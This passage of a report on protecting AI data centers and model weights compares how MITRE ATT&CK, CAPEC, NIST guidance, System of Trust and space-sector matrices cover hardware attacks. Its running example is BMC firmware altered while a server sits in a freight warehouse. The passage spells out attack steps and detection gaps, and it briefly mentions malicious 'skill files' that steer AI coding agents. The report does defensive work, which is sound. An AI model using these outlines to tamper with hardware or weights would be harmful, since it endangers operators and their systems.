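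PACT is much less useful for supply-chain attacks because it includes no techniques for intercepting hardware in transit or altering components or firmware. In the running example, it could describe how someone got into the freight warehouse, but not what they did to the BMC.

PACT also provides little evidence for its entries. The project describes itself as community-built and derived from real-world observations, but its published descriptions do not identify any incidents. slashsec's *Manipulate Physical Access Controls* (2026), an entry created on June 22, lists slashsec as its only contributor and has no section for recorded cases. Livermore had asked for clearly cited sources and examples of each technique in use. The techniques are plausible, and several match the burglaries and robberies described earlier, but readers have little means of checking where the entries came from.

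slashsec's *Assets* partly addresses the problem of missing evidence by listing 12 kinds of physical security record, including door events, visitor sign-ins, guard patrols and changes in who holds portable equipment. An operator could compare these with computer logs to reconstruct an intrusion at its own site. It would not learn what happened in a freight company's warehouse unless that company kept similar records and shared them.

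PACT also has competitors. jgulyash (2025) plans 154 entries for *THREAT Matrix*, another response to Livermore's study, but the 34 released so far concern attacks on people, and the part on facilities is unfinished. The announcement of *FORTRESS*, a talk at the NolaCon security conference, states that physical environments have no structure comparable to the cyber frameworks and proposes one.

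## How MITRE ATT&amp;CK records hardware and firmware attacks

PACT and its competitors take their structure from MITRE ATT&CK, which has a few entries on hardware and firmware attacks. Many security teams use ATT&CK to choose which attacks to watch for, so they may give little attention to a method it covers thinly.

### A catalog of observed attacks

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalog to exercises that MITRE ran on part of its own network. One team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common list of what real attackers did. MITRE assumed in these exercises that the attacker had already got in, so the first version, from September 2013, concentrated on what attackers do inside a Windows network.

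ATT&CK had 96 techniques when MITRE published it in May 2015. Version 20, released in October 2026, had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its matrix for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Separate matrices cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

ATT&CK describes an attack at several levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as Initial Access (getting into the network) or Exfiltration (taking data out). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A procedure is a recorded instance of either, usually tied to a named group or piece of malware. Entries also list mitigations. Version 18 added detection strategies, which describe what defenders should look for in their records, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025).

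Strom and colleagues limit ATT&CK to external adversaries who break into and operate inside computer networks. They do not claim to list every possible attack on software, and they refer readers who want such a list to CAPEC, another MITRE catalog.

### What the entries contain

Five entries are closest to the attacks on AI hardware:

| Entry | Recorded cases | Mitigations | What the detection advice watches |
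|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware Additions (T1200) | One group, DarkVishnya | Network access control, blocking unknown devices | New devices appearing on a computer or network |
| Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Five, all involving software or service providers | Six, mostly for software | Software installation and first use |
| Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | None | Boot integrity | Firmware versions, startup checks and hardware inventory |
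| System Firmware (T1542.001) | Three pieces of malware | Boot integrity, account controls, updates | Unexpected firmware writes and uploads |
| Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Equation and Cyclops Blink | Updates | Driver activity, firmware-writing tools and integrity checks |

Version 20, the latest release, seems to have changed little in how ATT&CK records hardware and firmware attacks. It kept the hardware supply-chain entry under the same name. The changes MITRE highlights concern AI-related techniques, attacks on US water utilities and a breach of Mexican government systems.

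The Hardware Additions entry in MITRE ATT&CK covers devices that an attacker physically connects to a system or network. Their listed capabilities include tapping network traffic, typing commands and adding a wireless access point. Some can read the operating system's memory through direct memory access, a feature that lets hardware reach memory without going through the processor. The entry describes public references to real attackers' use of these devices as "scarce" but notes that many professional testers use them.

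MITRE created this entry in April 2018. The only case it now cites is the DarkVishnya bank robberies, which Kaspersky described later that year. MITRE revised the entry in October 2025 but did not add the Raspberry Pi that Group-IB had found in an Indonesian bank, so public evidence is scarce, but slightly less so than the entry suggests.

MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) lists nine ways to tamper with products before they reach a customer, most of which concern software. The last is "Shipment interdiction", with no explanation of how it works or how to detect it. Two of the entry's five cases are Lumma Stealer and Raccoon Stealer, data-stealing programs that spread through downloads of pirated software.

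In the more specific hardware sub-technique, MITRE warns that altered hardware or firmware, including in servers, can give an attacker a high degree of control and be hard to detect. As of August 2026, the entry cited no such attack. The only mitigation it lists is to use a secure startup process with a Trusted Platform Module and check whether the main startup code is vulnerable to modification. A check for vulnerability may not reveal that someone has already changed the code, and neither that check nor a check for changes necessarily covers the BMC.

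Software supply-chain attacks get much more attention. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* sub-entry on software dependencies and development tools cites ten groups or pieces of malware. By November 2026, it also covered malicious "skill files", which give instructions to AI coding agents, citing reports published earlier that year. MITRE can evidently add a method within months of researchers documenting it.

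ATT&CK records firmware attacks under a technique called Pre-OS Boot, which covers code that runs before the operating system. *T1542 Pre-OS Boot*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists five sub-techniques. System Firmware and Component Firmware are the most relevant to this report. The other three cover malicious code that loads the operating system, altered startup code in Cisco routers, and network devices that load their software from a server.

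MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) entry on system firmware covers the BIOS and UEFI. Its cases include LoJax, malware that hid in UEFI to keep remote access to a computer. The entry lists Windows and network devices as platforms, but not Linux, which most AI servers run. A team that filters ATT&CK for Linux could therefore miss the entry.

A BMC fits better under Component Firmware, although the entry does not mention one. This entry, also part of MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), covers firmware other than the main startup code and warns that it may have weaker integrity checks. Its two cases are the group Equation, which could overwrite the firmware on some manufacturers' hard drives, and the malware Cyclops Blink, which altered genuine firmware as devices, including WatchGuard's, downloaded it.

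The only mitigation the entry lists is regular firmware updates, which can close flaws before an attacker uses them. Updates are much less reliable once an attacker has compromised the device. Cyclops Blink survived by corrupting the update, and the BMC implant iLOBleed faked the installation of new firmware.

### Removable media and drives carried out by hand

MITRE's *Replication Through Removable Media* covers malware that enters computers, including those on isolated networks, through USB drives or similar devices. An attacker can put the malware on the drive directly, tamper with the computer that formats the drive, or alter the drive's firmware.

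The industrial version, also called *Replication Through Removable Media*, adds that an attacker may rely on a supplier or contractor who doesn't know the drive is infected. Its example is the German nuclear plant at Gundremmingen, where operators found malware on 18 removable drives and a computer with no internet connection. A repair technician's diagnostic drive could carry malware into an AI data center in the same way.

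ATT&CK has a separate technique for taking data out on a physical device, MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2017), which includes copying files to an external drive, phone or MP3 player. The USB sub-technique, in MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), cites Agent.btz, malware that wrote a file with information about an infected computer to every USB flash drive connected to it.

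Copying a terabyte of weights onto a portable drive during an intrusion fits this technique well. Stealing the server's own drive is harder to classify, because nobody copies anything and the computer may record only a failed disk. Stealing the whole server is also hard to classify.

### The running example, technique by technique

The BMC altered in freight uses several ATT&CK techniques, but some of its physical steps have no entry:

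| Step | Closest place in ATT&CK |
|---|---|
| Learn what the operator ordered and when it will ship | Gather Victim Org Information, under Reconnaissance |
| Write and test the altered firmware | Develop Capabilities, under Resource Development |
| Divert the shipment | No technique, only the words "Shipment interdiction" under T1195 |
| Enter the freight warehouse, if the attacker has no inside help | None |
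| Open the package and the server | None |
| Write the altered firmware to the BMC's chip | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) |
| Reseal the package and return it to the carrier | None |
| Keep control after the operator installs the server | Component Firmware (T1542.002) |
| Contact the implant and capture a key or password | Command and Control, then Credential Access |
| Copy the weights | Exfiltration |

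A server altered at the factory would get almost the same list. The record would show that someone changed the hardware before delivery, but not whether they did it at the manufacturer or in a warehouse. This matters to the operator because seals and custody records address only tampering in transit.

Timing also affects the classification. An attack belongs under the hardware supply chain if the attacker fits a memory interposer during shipping, but counts as a hardware addition if a dishonest technician fits the same device after installation. An investigator who finds an interposer in a running server may not know when it was fitted, and therefore which entry applies.

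Translating incident records into ATT&CK can blur the distinction further. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has linked ATT&CK to VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents. VERIS has separate labels for physical access and hardware tampering, but the center links both to ATT&CK's Hardware Additions. An analyst who starts from the hardware tampering label may therefore arrive at an entry about added devices when the attacker only changed firmware. The center's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* links that broader technique to business partners and software updates, but not to shipping.

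A defender who followed ATT&CK's detection advice would also miss the alteration itself. For component firmware on Linux, MITRE recommends watching for firmware-writing tools and unusual requests to a device. An attacker who connects directly to the BMC's chip in a warehouse uses none of the server's own tools, so the server's logs would not record the change.

The operator could still detect the altered BMC by comparing its firmware with an expected version, a check included in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.002 Pre-OS Boot* (2025). But the expected version has to come from the manufacturer. If the operator instead uses the firmware recorded on arrival, later checks will compare the altered code with itself and find no change.

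### Why the physical steps are missing

The gap exists partly because ATT&CK relies on published cases, and few people have published forensic reports on intercepted servers. But the NSA's article on interdiction has been public since 2014, with photographs, and the hardware supply-chain entry still cites no case. This may be because the article describes an operation without identifying the implant or the traces it left, which gives defenders little to search for.

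ATT&CK has no technique for entering a building, and this must come from a decision about what ATT&CK covers rather than from a lack of evidence. Kaspersky's account of DarkVishnya described the disguises that got the robbers into the banks. The case was public and MITRE was already using it, but MITRE's entry records that the robbers connected the devices and leaves out how they reached the room.

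ATT&CK's focus on detection is a more plausible reason. MITRE designed it to help defenders find intruders through computer and network records, and a warehouse door creates no such records unless someone connects it to a computer or network. Yet ATT&CK includes some steps even though defenders can rarely see or log them. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*) examined the detection rules of three commercial security products in October 2022. Between them, the products had rules for only four of ATT&CK's ten reconnaissance techniques and two of its seven techniques for preparing an attack.

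ATT&CK's division into platforms is the explanation that best fits the omissions. Each entry applies to particular kinds of system, such as Windows, Linux, network devices or online software, and doors and parcels don't belong to any of them. An attacker's preparations don't either, but MITRE covered those in 2017 with a separate model, PRE-ATT&CK. It could do the same for physical steps, which is close to what Livermore recommended in 2023.

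A smaller change would be for MITRE to add a list of asset types, including BMCs, to the Enterprise matrix. The ICS matrix already lists 18, and its detection strategies have referred to them since version 20. With a similar list, an analyst could search for every Enterprise technique that affects BMCs instead of having to infer that a BMC counts as a component.

### The case for requiring evidence

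The evidence rule helps keep the catalog short enough to use, because anyone can invent a plausible attack on a server. Tying techniques to recorded cases also lets defenders check how an attacker used a method, against whom, and with what tools.

The rule keeps disputed cases such as Supermicro out of ATT&CK. If MITRE had recorded the attack described in Bloomberg's 2018 report, thousands of security teams might have planned around something that nobody has confirmed. PACT's entries name no incidents, which creates the opposite risk.

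MITRE applies the rule with some flexibility. It included hardware supply-chain attacks without any recorded case, and hardware additions because tools for them had been demonstrated. That seems a reasonable compromise, because researchers have shown that both work. By the same standard, MITRE could add a technique for interdiction, since the NSA's documents are stronger evidence for it than a laboratory demonstration would be.

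The rule's main drawback is that it favors attacks that somebody discovered and reported. Software attacks leave copies that many researchers can examine, while an altered server may stay in one building until its owner discards it. State operations rarely become public, as RAND's experts noted, so an AI developer worried mainly about states should not take a lack of recorded cases as a sign of low risk.

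### When a team measures security by coverage

Many organizations go beyond using ATT&CK as a vocabulary and treat it as a scorecard. In a 2020 survey cited by Virkud and colleagues, 57% of security professionals said they used it to evaluate how well their security products worked. The usual measure is simple:

**coverage = techniques with at least one detection rule / all techniques**

Virkud and colleagues calculated it for the three products, using the 191 techniques in version 11:

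| Product | Detection rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |

Excluding rules for low- and medium-risk activity reduced coverage to 25–26%. Teams are less likely to act on alerts from those rules, so the higher figures partly reflect alerts that may go unread.

No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, including two of the nine for initial access and five of the nine for exfiltration. Some techniques look too much like normal work. Detecting others requires knowledge of a particular company's network, and still others happen on systems that the products do not monitor. Much of a hardware attack falls into that last group, so buying more rules of the same kind would not help an operator detect what happens in a freight warehouse, for example.

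A team can also score high on coverage without detecting hardware attacks. Suppose it has a rule for every technique in version 20 except Hardware Additions, Supply Chain Compromise, Pre-OS Boot, and the two for removable media and physical exfiltration. It would cover 222 of 227 techniques, or almost 98%, but none of the hardware routes in ATT&CK. The physical steps that ATT&CK leaves out would not lower the score, because they are not among the 227.

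Even a rule labeled Supply Chain Compromise may have nothing to do with hardware. Virkud and colleagues found that the products did not usually label their rules by sub-technique. One rule that detects a suspicious software package could therefore mark the whole technique as covered, including altered server boards. A manager looking at a heatmap that colors covered techniques green could not tell that the rule detects only software.

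Vendors sometimes assign overlapping behavior to different ATT&CK techniques. Virkud and colleagues found cases of this when they examined 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two sets of rules named. They concluded that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect. Their data predate the current products and ATT&CK version, so the percentages have probably changed, but higher coverage would not make the labels consistent.

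Strom and colleagues had already warned that covering every technique is unrealistic and that ATT&CK is not a checklist. Their example is a command that shows a computer's network settings. Administrators use it as well as attackers, so an alert for every use would overwhelm analysts. Logging the command may be enough.

A newer measure from MITRE's research center addresses some of these problems. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into implementations, or distinct ways of carrying it out. If a team detects two of a technique's eight known implementations, its score for that technique is 2/8 instead of a green box. The method also rates how hard a signal is for an attacker to avoid and how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity. A case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon's behavior, summarized in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*,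 showed that high technique coverage can hide gaps in these finer measures.

Hardware Additions shows why this would be an improvement. MITRE describes devices that can tap traffic, alter it, type commands, read memory or add a wireless network. If each of these counted as one implementation, a team that detects only devices posing as keyboards would score 1/5. That score would reflect the team's coverage much more accurately than a green box, and the team could use it to see what to work on.

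The method will probably be less useful for altered hardware. Feffer and colleagues built their list of implementations from ATT&CK's text, its recorded cases and a public collection of attack tests, and their detailed data on log sources cover Windows. ATT&CK's entry on hardware supply-chain attacks has no recorded cases, and a passive interposer produces no Windows event. An operator needs a separate measure for these attacks, such as the share of its servers whose BMC firmware it has compared with the manufacturer's version.

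### What the space-sector matrices add

Two space organizations have adapted ATT&CK's format to cover hardware attacks in more detail than ATT&CK does. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization, publishes SPARTA, and the European Space Agency (ESA) publishes SPACE-SHIELD. Space companies have good reason to care about hardware altered before delivery because they can rarely replace a part once a satellite is in orbit.

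SPARTA's hardware entry began as a close copy of ATT&CK's wording. The original version, in Aerospace Corporation's *Compromise Supply Chain* (2022), added programmable and custom-made chips and listed eight countermeasures where ATT&CK has one. Several apply directly to an AI server: identifying the most critical parts, reviewing suppliers before signing a contract, buying from the original manufacturer, and having accredited foundries make custom chips. Another is physical inspection and tamper-proof protection during shipping, the closest any of these entries comes to addressing interdiction.

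The later definition, which MITRE reproduces in D3FEND, its catalog of defenses, covers more of the attacker's options. An attacker might leave a chip's debugging connection active, switch off its security fuses, or tamper with the factory equipment that programs the chips. If the attacker alters the master copy of the firmware, every unit in the batch gets the same weakness. The definition also highlights supervisory controllers, because a small change in one can affect what the other parts trust. A BMC has a similar role in a server, so this definition fits the running example better than ATT&CK's does. But D3FEND does not yet link the entry to the components it affects, so readers cannot use it to find suitable defenses.

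SPACE-SHIELD's entry is shorter and gives less hope of prevention. ESA's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2022) describes custom or counterfeit parts that damage a system, make it less reliable or provide a backdoor. It states that the attack is hard to stop with preventive controls because it abuses "system features". That reasoning is weak for a counterfeit part, which an attacker can install without abusing any feature. SPARTA also recommends a preventive control, which is to buy from the original manufacturer.

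ESA is more convincing on firmware. Its *Pre-OS Boot* (2022) includes components that an attacker modifies or replaces before launch, and warns that they are very hard to detect because most defenses work at higher levels. ATT&CK treats altering firmware mainly as something an intruder does to a computer already in use. ESA's version makes it easier to record a device that arrived already compromised.

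Neither matrix names an incident in its hardware entry, so both lack some of the rigor that makes ATT&CK credible. They are more useful to an AI operator for deciding what to ask suppliers than as evidence of what attackers do. They also don't describe how an attacker diverts, opens and reseals a shipment, although the inspection and tamper protection that SPARTA recommends could reveal the opening and resealing.

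## CAPEC, NIST guidance and MITRE System of Trust

ATT&CK documents what attackers have done inside computer networks. To keep an altered server out of its data center, a security team also needs to know how someone could alter one, which controls to apply, and which suppliers to trust. Three US references each address one of these questions. CAPEC, MITRE's catalog of attack patterns, describes attack methods whether or not anyone has recorded a case. NIST's guidance covers how to manage risk and choose controls. MITRE's System of Trust (SoT) gives buyers a structured set of questions about suppliers, products and services.

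### CAPEC's supply-chain, hardware and physical branches

MITRE's *Domains of Attack* arranges the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) catalog as a tree, with broad categories at the top, abstract "meta" patterns below them, and more specific "standard" and "detailed" patterns at the bottom.

MITRE's *Supply Chain* category covers tampering with hardware, software or services to spy, steal critical data or technology, or cause disruption. Of its eight meta patterns, the three closest to AI hardware are Modification During Manufacture, Manipulation During Distribution and Hardware Integrity Attack.

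CAPEC separates hardware changes made during manufacture, such as an altered chip layout, from those made during distribution, such as a change made in a freight warehouse. ATT&CK puts both under one hardware entry. MITRE's *Modification During Manufacture* describes deliberate manipulation of design specifications as the greatest risk at the manufacturing stage. Dorschel and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind, a cell swap in a processor layout.

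CAPEC's Malicious Hardware Update pattern covers attacks in which a tampered part gets into a machine during a repair or upgrade. It includes cases where the attacker tricks the owner into replacing a good part. Server Motherboard Compromise covers malware placed in a server board's flash memory and is one of the closest matches for an altered BMC.

In its pattern for substituted components, MITRE gives the example of an attacker who changes a component in a card reader while it is in a warehouse. After the victim installs the reader, the attacker gets through the checkpoint with their own card. An AI developer that inspects only its servers would miss this attack.

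CAPEC's physical-security branch includes Physical Theft and Bypassing Physical Security, which has more specific patterns for picking locks and cloning access cards. These patterns make CAPEC more useful than ATT&CK for recording a break-in or a stolen server, though the lock and card patterns suit a quiet entry better than a robbery like the one at C I Host. Outside this branch, CAPEC has a pattern for compromising emanations.

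### Two CAPEC entries in full

MITRE's *Manipulation During Distribution* (CAPEC-439) is a meta pattern, so it gives few practical details. It describes an attacker who undermines a product's integrity somewhere in the distribution channel, where the product may pass through several suppliers and integrators. Both of its examples involve insiders, one at an equipment maker and one at a contractor that packages or tests products. The three more specific patterns under it are *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement*, *Malicious Software Implanted* and *Rogue Integration Procedures*.

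MITRE's *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement* (CAPEC-522) is much more detailed. It divides the attack into four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a system and a component to replace, using published schematics or by examining a purchased copy.
2. The attacker studies how the system travels from manufacturer to customer and looks for a place to reach it, such as a warehouse.
3. The attacker tests a replacement that does the original part's job and also has a hidden function.
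4. The attacker swaps the parts before the system reaches the victim.

The attacker needs physical access to the system between the factory and the victim's site, advanced knowledge of its design, and the ability to make replacement parts. In MITRE's example, the attacker replaces a math processor card during shipment. The new card works normally but lets the attacker communicate with the system and use it to attack the rest of the network.

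These steps match much of what the NSA's documents describe, but they leave out resealing the package and returning it before anyone misses it. They also barely cover finding a particular buyer's order, which took the NSA considerable effort in 2013. An operator that planned its defenses from CAPEC-522 alone might overlook its own purchasing records as a target.

The suggested defenses are vetted couriers, anti-tamper devices, tamper-evident packaging and inspection on arrival. Most of these apply before the buyer switches the server on, unlike ATT&CK's startup check.

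MITRE rates the likelihood of component replacement as "Low" and its typical severity as "High", and gives Malicious Hardware Update the same ratings. The component replacement entry does not specify which attackers or targets its likelihood rating applies to. Its revision history shows one change to the likelihood field, in 2015, long before large AI models existed. The rating may be right for an average company but wrong for a developer that a leading state is targeting. RAND avoids this problem by rating each attack vector separately for different grades of attacker.

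### CAPEC's debt to MITRE's 2013 catalog

CAPEC's supply-chain patterns draw heavily on work MITRE did for the US Defense Department. *A Supply Chain Attack Framework* (Miller, 2013) described a catalog of malicious insertion across the whole acquisition lifecycle, from early development to maintenance. The catalog was to include threats, vulnerabilities and countermeasures, so that engineers could match each attack to a response.

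MITRE added the supply-chain category and both patterns described above to CAPEC on June 23, 2014, the year after Miller's study, which the component replacement entry cites. The military origin explains why MITRE took interception and tampering seriously without waiting for a public case. It may also explain why CAPEC emphasizes how an altered part gets into a system rather than what the attacker does with it afterwards.

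Robert Martin, a MITRE engineer who led CAPEC when it began, told its users in February 2022 that the catalog still had a large gap. In *Supply Chain Attacks*, he pointed out that goods move through loading docks, storage facilities and railroad yards, while orders and money move separately. An attacker could target any of these, but CAPEC did not address them directly. Another participant asked for signs that an attack had already happened, as well as descriptions of how to carry one out. Martin replied that people could easily record a broken seal or torn shrink wrap, but that nobody did so automatically.

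### Maintenance since 2023

MITRE released three more versions of CAPEC after that talk. The last, version 3.9, added four patterns on January 24, 2023, for a total of 559, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2023). In January 2026, the newest item on that page was still a March 2023 note thanking users for answering a survey. The board that once oversaw both CAPEC and CWE, MITRE's list of software and hardware weaknesses, now appears in MITRE's *CWE Board* under CWE's name alone.

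CAPEC looks dormant, although MITRE does not appear to have announced that it is closed. The catalog's links to ATT&CK date from version 12, and ATT&CK has since reached version 20. The older patterns are still useful because the basic steps of intercepting a shipment have not changed much. But the catalog probably does not include the 2025 memory-interposer attacks or the BMC flaws disclosed since then.

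### NIST's three organizational levels

NIST's SP 800-161, on supply-chain risk management, is about decisions inside the buyer's organization. The 2022 revision assigns them to three levels. The last column applies them to an AI developer:

| Level | Who acts | What they produce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enterprise | Senior executives | Strategy, policy and limits on acceptable risk | Decide that theft of weights by a foreign state is a risk the company must plan for |
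| 2. Mission and business process | Managers of programs or business units | Requirements for a particular activity | Require custody records for every server in the training cluster |
| 3. Operational | System owners, engineers and buyers | A plan for each system, with specific controls | Compare the BMC firmware on a delivered server with the manufacturer's version |

Information should flow both ways between executives and engineers. If executives never decide whether hostile states are within scope, the engineer who receives the servers has no basis for delaying installation to inspect them. Executives may also believe their policy is working if engineers don't report that half the servers arrived without seal numbers.

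Neither CAPEC nor ATT&CK assigns this responsibility to anyone. SP 800-161 does, but it leaves the buyer to judge how likely each attack is. NIST asks organizations to consider an attacker's capability and intent when they assess risk, but it doesn't supply a probability for something like an altered BMC. Two developers could follow the guidance and reach different conclusions about whether to inspect their servers.

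### Controls in SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. Its physical and environmental protection family (PE) mainly protects the organization's own site. The supply chain risk management family (SR), which NIST added in 2020, covers products and their suppliers.

| Control | What the organization does | Use against hardware attacks |
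|---|---|---|
| PE-3, physical access control | Checks who enters and guards the entrances | Delays or stops an intruder |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorizes and records equipment entering or leaving | Can expose an unapproved device or a missing drive |
| PE-19, information leakage | Protects against electromagnetic emanations | Limits what a nearby sensor can record |
| SR-4, provenance | Keeps a history of where components came from and who changed them | Can reveal a gap in custody |
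| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Runs a program to protect products from tampering | Makes alteration harder or more visible |
| SR-10, inspection | Examines equipment at random, at set times or when something looks wrong | Can find an implant or altered firmware |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Detects, excludes and reports counterfeit parts | Can expose a substituted part |

These controls overlap with CAPEC's suggested defenses but are easier to write into a contract or check in an audit. They also cover hardware under repair. An enhancement to SR-11 calls for the organization to keep control of parts awaiting service or return to use, which addresses the attack route in CAPEC's Malicious Hardware Update.

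NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. All three include inspection and component authenticity, but only the high baseline includes tamper resistance and detection. None includes provenance or protection against emanations. A developer that classifies its model servers as moderate could therefore meet the baseline without a tamper-protection program. It can add controls beyond the baseline, but only if someone recognizes the need for them.

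Controls are also worded broadly. An organization could satisfy SR-10 by looking inside one server in a thousand or by reading the firmware of every machine, so an auditor who sees that inspections took place may learn little about how likely they were to find anything.

### What NIST's demonstration verified

In SP 1800-34, Boyens and colleagues built a working system to show how buyers could check a delivered device. NIST's cybersecurity center worked with the NSA, the firmware security company Eclypsium, and manufacturers including Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate. The demonstration used commercially available laptops and servers.

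At the factory, the manufacturer creates a signed record of the device's components and ties it to the device's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). When the device arrives, the buyer's software verifies the signature and the chip's identity, then compares the components it finds with those in the record. The buyer repeats these checks while the device is in use and sends the results to its security team. Some of the tools also check firmware.

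This check is stronger than comparing a sticker with a packing list. The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case could move a label to a replica, but the replica would not have the original TPM. The check would also show a mismatch if a thief or repair technician swapped in a drive with a different serial number.

The checks are weaker against changes that leave the parts list intact. They would miss an altered BMC unless a firmware check covered it. A passive memory interposer reports no identity, so it might not appear in the comparison. The buyer also has to trust the factory record.

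Martin made a similar point about bills of materials, the parts lists that buyers increasingly ask for. A signature can confirm who issued the list and that nobody has changed it, but the buyer needs separate evidence that someone tested the product. SP 1800-34 shows that existing products can perform the checks, but the demonstration did not include attackers trying to evade them, so it gives no detection rate. The demonstration also did not include the multi-GPU servers that AI developers use, which contain many more separately programmable parts than a laptop.

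### How System of Trust is organized

MITRE publicly introduced the System of Trust (SoT) in 2022 for organizations deciding whether to trust a supplier. MITRE's *Navigating Supply Chain Challenges* (2024) lists SoT's aims as a common list of risks, consistent assessments and purchasing decisions based on data.

The hierarchy in MITRE's *SoT Body of Knowledge* starts with suppliers, supplies (meaning products) and services. Each is divided into risk categories and then sub-categories. The levels below list risk factors, which are specific things that could be wrong, and measures, which are mostly yes/no questions about those factors.

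MITRE's *High Sensitivity to Foreign Influence* (2023), a draft profile for buyers with that concern, shows how a broad worry becomes a question:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Supplier risks |
| Risk category | Supplier susceptibility |
| Sub-category | Susceptibility due to espionage |
| Risk factor | State-sponsored spies have targeted the supplier |
| Measure | Is there evidence that the company has been a target of state espionage? |

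A profile is a selection of risks for one type of buyer, because few organizations could work through the whole catalog. The catalog is also growing quickly:

| Version | Categories and sub-categories | Risk factors | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (June 2023) | 228 | 642 | Not stated |
| 1.4.1 (September 2025) | 243 | 701 | 1,363 |
| 1.5 draft (July 2026) | 262 | 755 | 2,144 |

The figures for version 1.4.1 come from MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025). In the 1.5 draft, MITRE (2026) increased the number of measures by 57% but the number of risk factors by only 8%, so most of the growth is in ways to assess risks already on the list.

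Several parts of the draft apply directly to AI hardware. The malicious taint category, which covers deliberate tampering, has separate sub-categories for manufacturing, transportation, packaging, facilities and maintenance. MITRE's hardware risk factors include products that cannot demonstrate a root of trust. Physical access to the infrastructure behind a service has its own sub-category, which is useful to a developer that rents its servers.

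The draft also has a risk factor for AI agent add-ons of unverified origin. It appears among the questions about a supplier's long-term financial health, presumably by mistake.

### Questions and scores

An assessor chooses a profile, removes questions that don't apply, and looks for evidence to answer the rest. Some answers come from public sources and others from the supplier, an outside certifier or, for governments, intelligence agencies. In MITRE's *System of Trust Framework*, a scoring algorithm then combines the answers using weights the buyer can adjust.

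A simple average could hide a serious problem. Suppose an assessor rates 20 equally important risks from 0 to 10. The supplier scores 10 for transportation, because nobody knows where its servers spend the night, and 1 for each of the others:

**average = (10 + 19 × 1) / 20 = 1.45**

The result looks reassuring even though the supplier failed on the point that matters most in the running example. MITRE's *Scoring Risk* says the method must not let low-risk findings dilute critical ones. MITRE's *SoT Assessment* keeps the top-level areas separate and displays them on radar charts, because good finances don't compensate for tampered goods.

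MITRE also wants assessors to show how much they don't know. Suppose a category has 20 equally weighted questions, and an assessor has answered 15 and found three risks. The final share of risks present could be from 15% to 40% (3/20 to 8/20). A buyer who sees that range can judge whether the missing answers are worth pursuing.

MITRE is inconsistent about what the scores mean. The framework's overview calls the method a "probabilistic risk assessment", but Martin said in 2022 that SoT was moving away from calculations of probability and impact because there were no statistics to base them on. His description fits the questions better, because a high score indicates that an assessor found signs of weakness and does not give the probability of an attack.

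The questions can also favor suppliers that know less about their own security. One measure in the 2023 profile is whether a supplier has had three or more documented security incidents, but a company that investigates carefully may document more incidents than one that never looks. Evidence of state espionage is similarly easier to find at a supplier with a good security team.

### Published use and validation

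Little public evidence shows how well SoT works. The Industry IoT Consortium (2022) published a sample assessment that used public data on 11 suppliers, picked out three and presented one in detail. The assessment shows that assessors can use the method to compare suppliers, but not that suppliers with worse scores were more likely to deliver compromised products. Testing that would require reliable records of which suppliers had delivered altered hardware, which Martin said do not exist.

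By June 2023, MITRE listed more than 40 organizations in SoT's community, including Intel, Dell, Cisco and Microsoft. Their participation suggests that SoT's questions reflect real purchasing concerns. It is weaker evidence that these organizations use SoT, because they may only have commented on drafts, and some are suppliers with an interest in how buyers assess them.

MITRE's *Risk Model Manager (RMM)* describes the tool for building profiles as a prototype, and MITRE's *Risk Model Manager Access Registration Form* gives outside users view-only access. MITRE expects organizations to export the questions and keep their completed assessments private because the answers are sensitive. Some organizations may therefore have had success that outsiders cannot verify.

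### The running example in all three

For the BMC altered in freight, the references give a developer different things to work with:

| Step | CAPEC | NIST | System of Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker learns when the server will ship | Study of the shipping route, in the second step of CAPEC-522 | SR-7, which protects information about the supply chain | Supplier organizational security |
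| The attacker reaches the server in a warehouse | A prerequisite of CAPEC-522 | SR-4 and requirements for the carrier | Transportation integrity |
| The attacker rewrites the BMC's firmware | Malicious Software Implanted, under CAPEC-439 | SR-9, and SP 800-193 for firmware that can detect changes | Malicious taint, and the root-of-trust factor |
| The attacker reseals the package | Tamper-evident packaging, as a defense | SR-9 | Packaging integrity |
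| The operator accepts the server | Inspection on arrival, as a defense | SR-10 and the checks in SP 1800-34 | An earlier assessment may have led the operator to choose another supplier or carrier |
| The attacker captures a key and copies the weights | Left to "follow up attacks" | Separate controls for keys, accounts and outgoing data | No direct equivalent, because the assessment concerns the supplier |

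Unlike ATT&CK, all three references address the warehouse and the package in some way. CAPEC also classifies the tampering as a distribution attack. Its component replacement pattern would not fit here, because the attacker changes code without replacing any parts. Converting the record to ATT&CK would lose some of this detail, because CAPEC links distribution attacks to ATT&CK's general supply-chain technique.

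An assessment that covers only the server maker could miss the attack. The maker may have excellent finances and guards while the freight company leaves its warehouse unlocked. SoT has questions about transportation, but the buyer has to know which carriers handle the server, and Martin noted that customers often can't see beyond their direct supplier.

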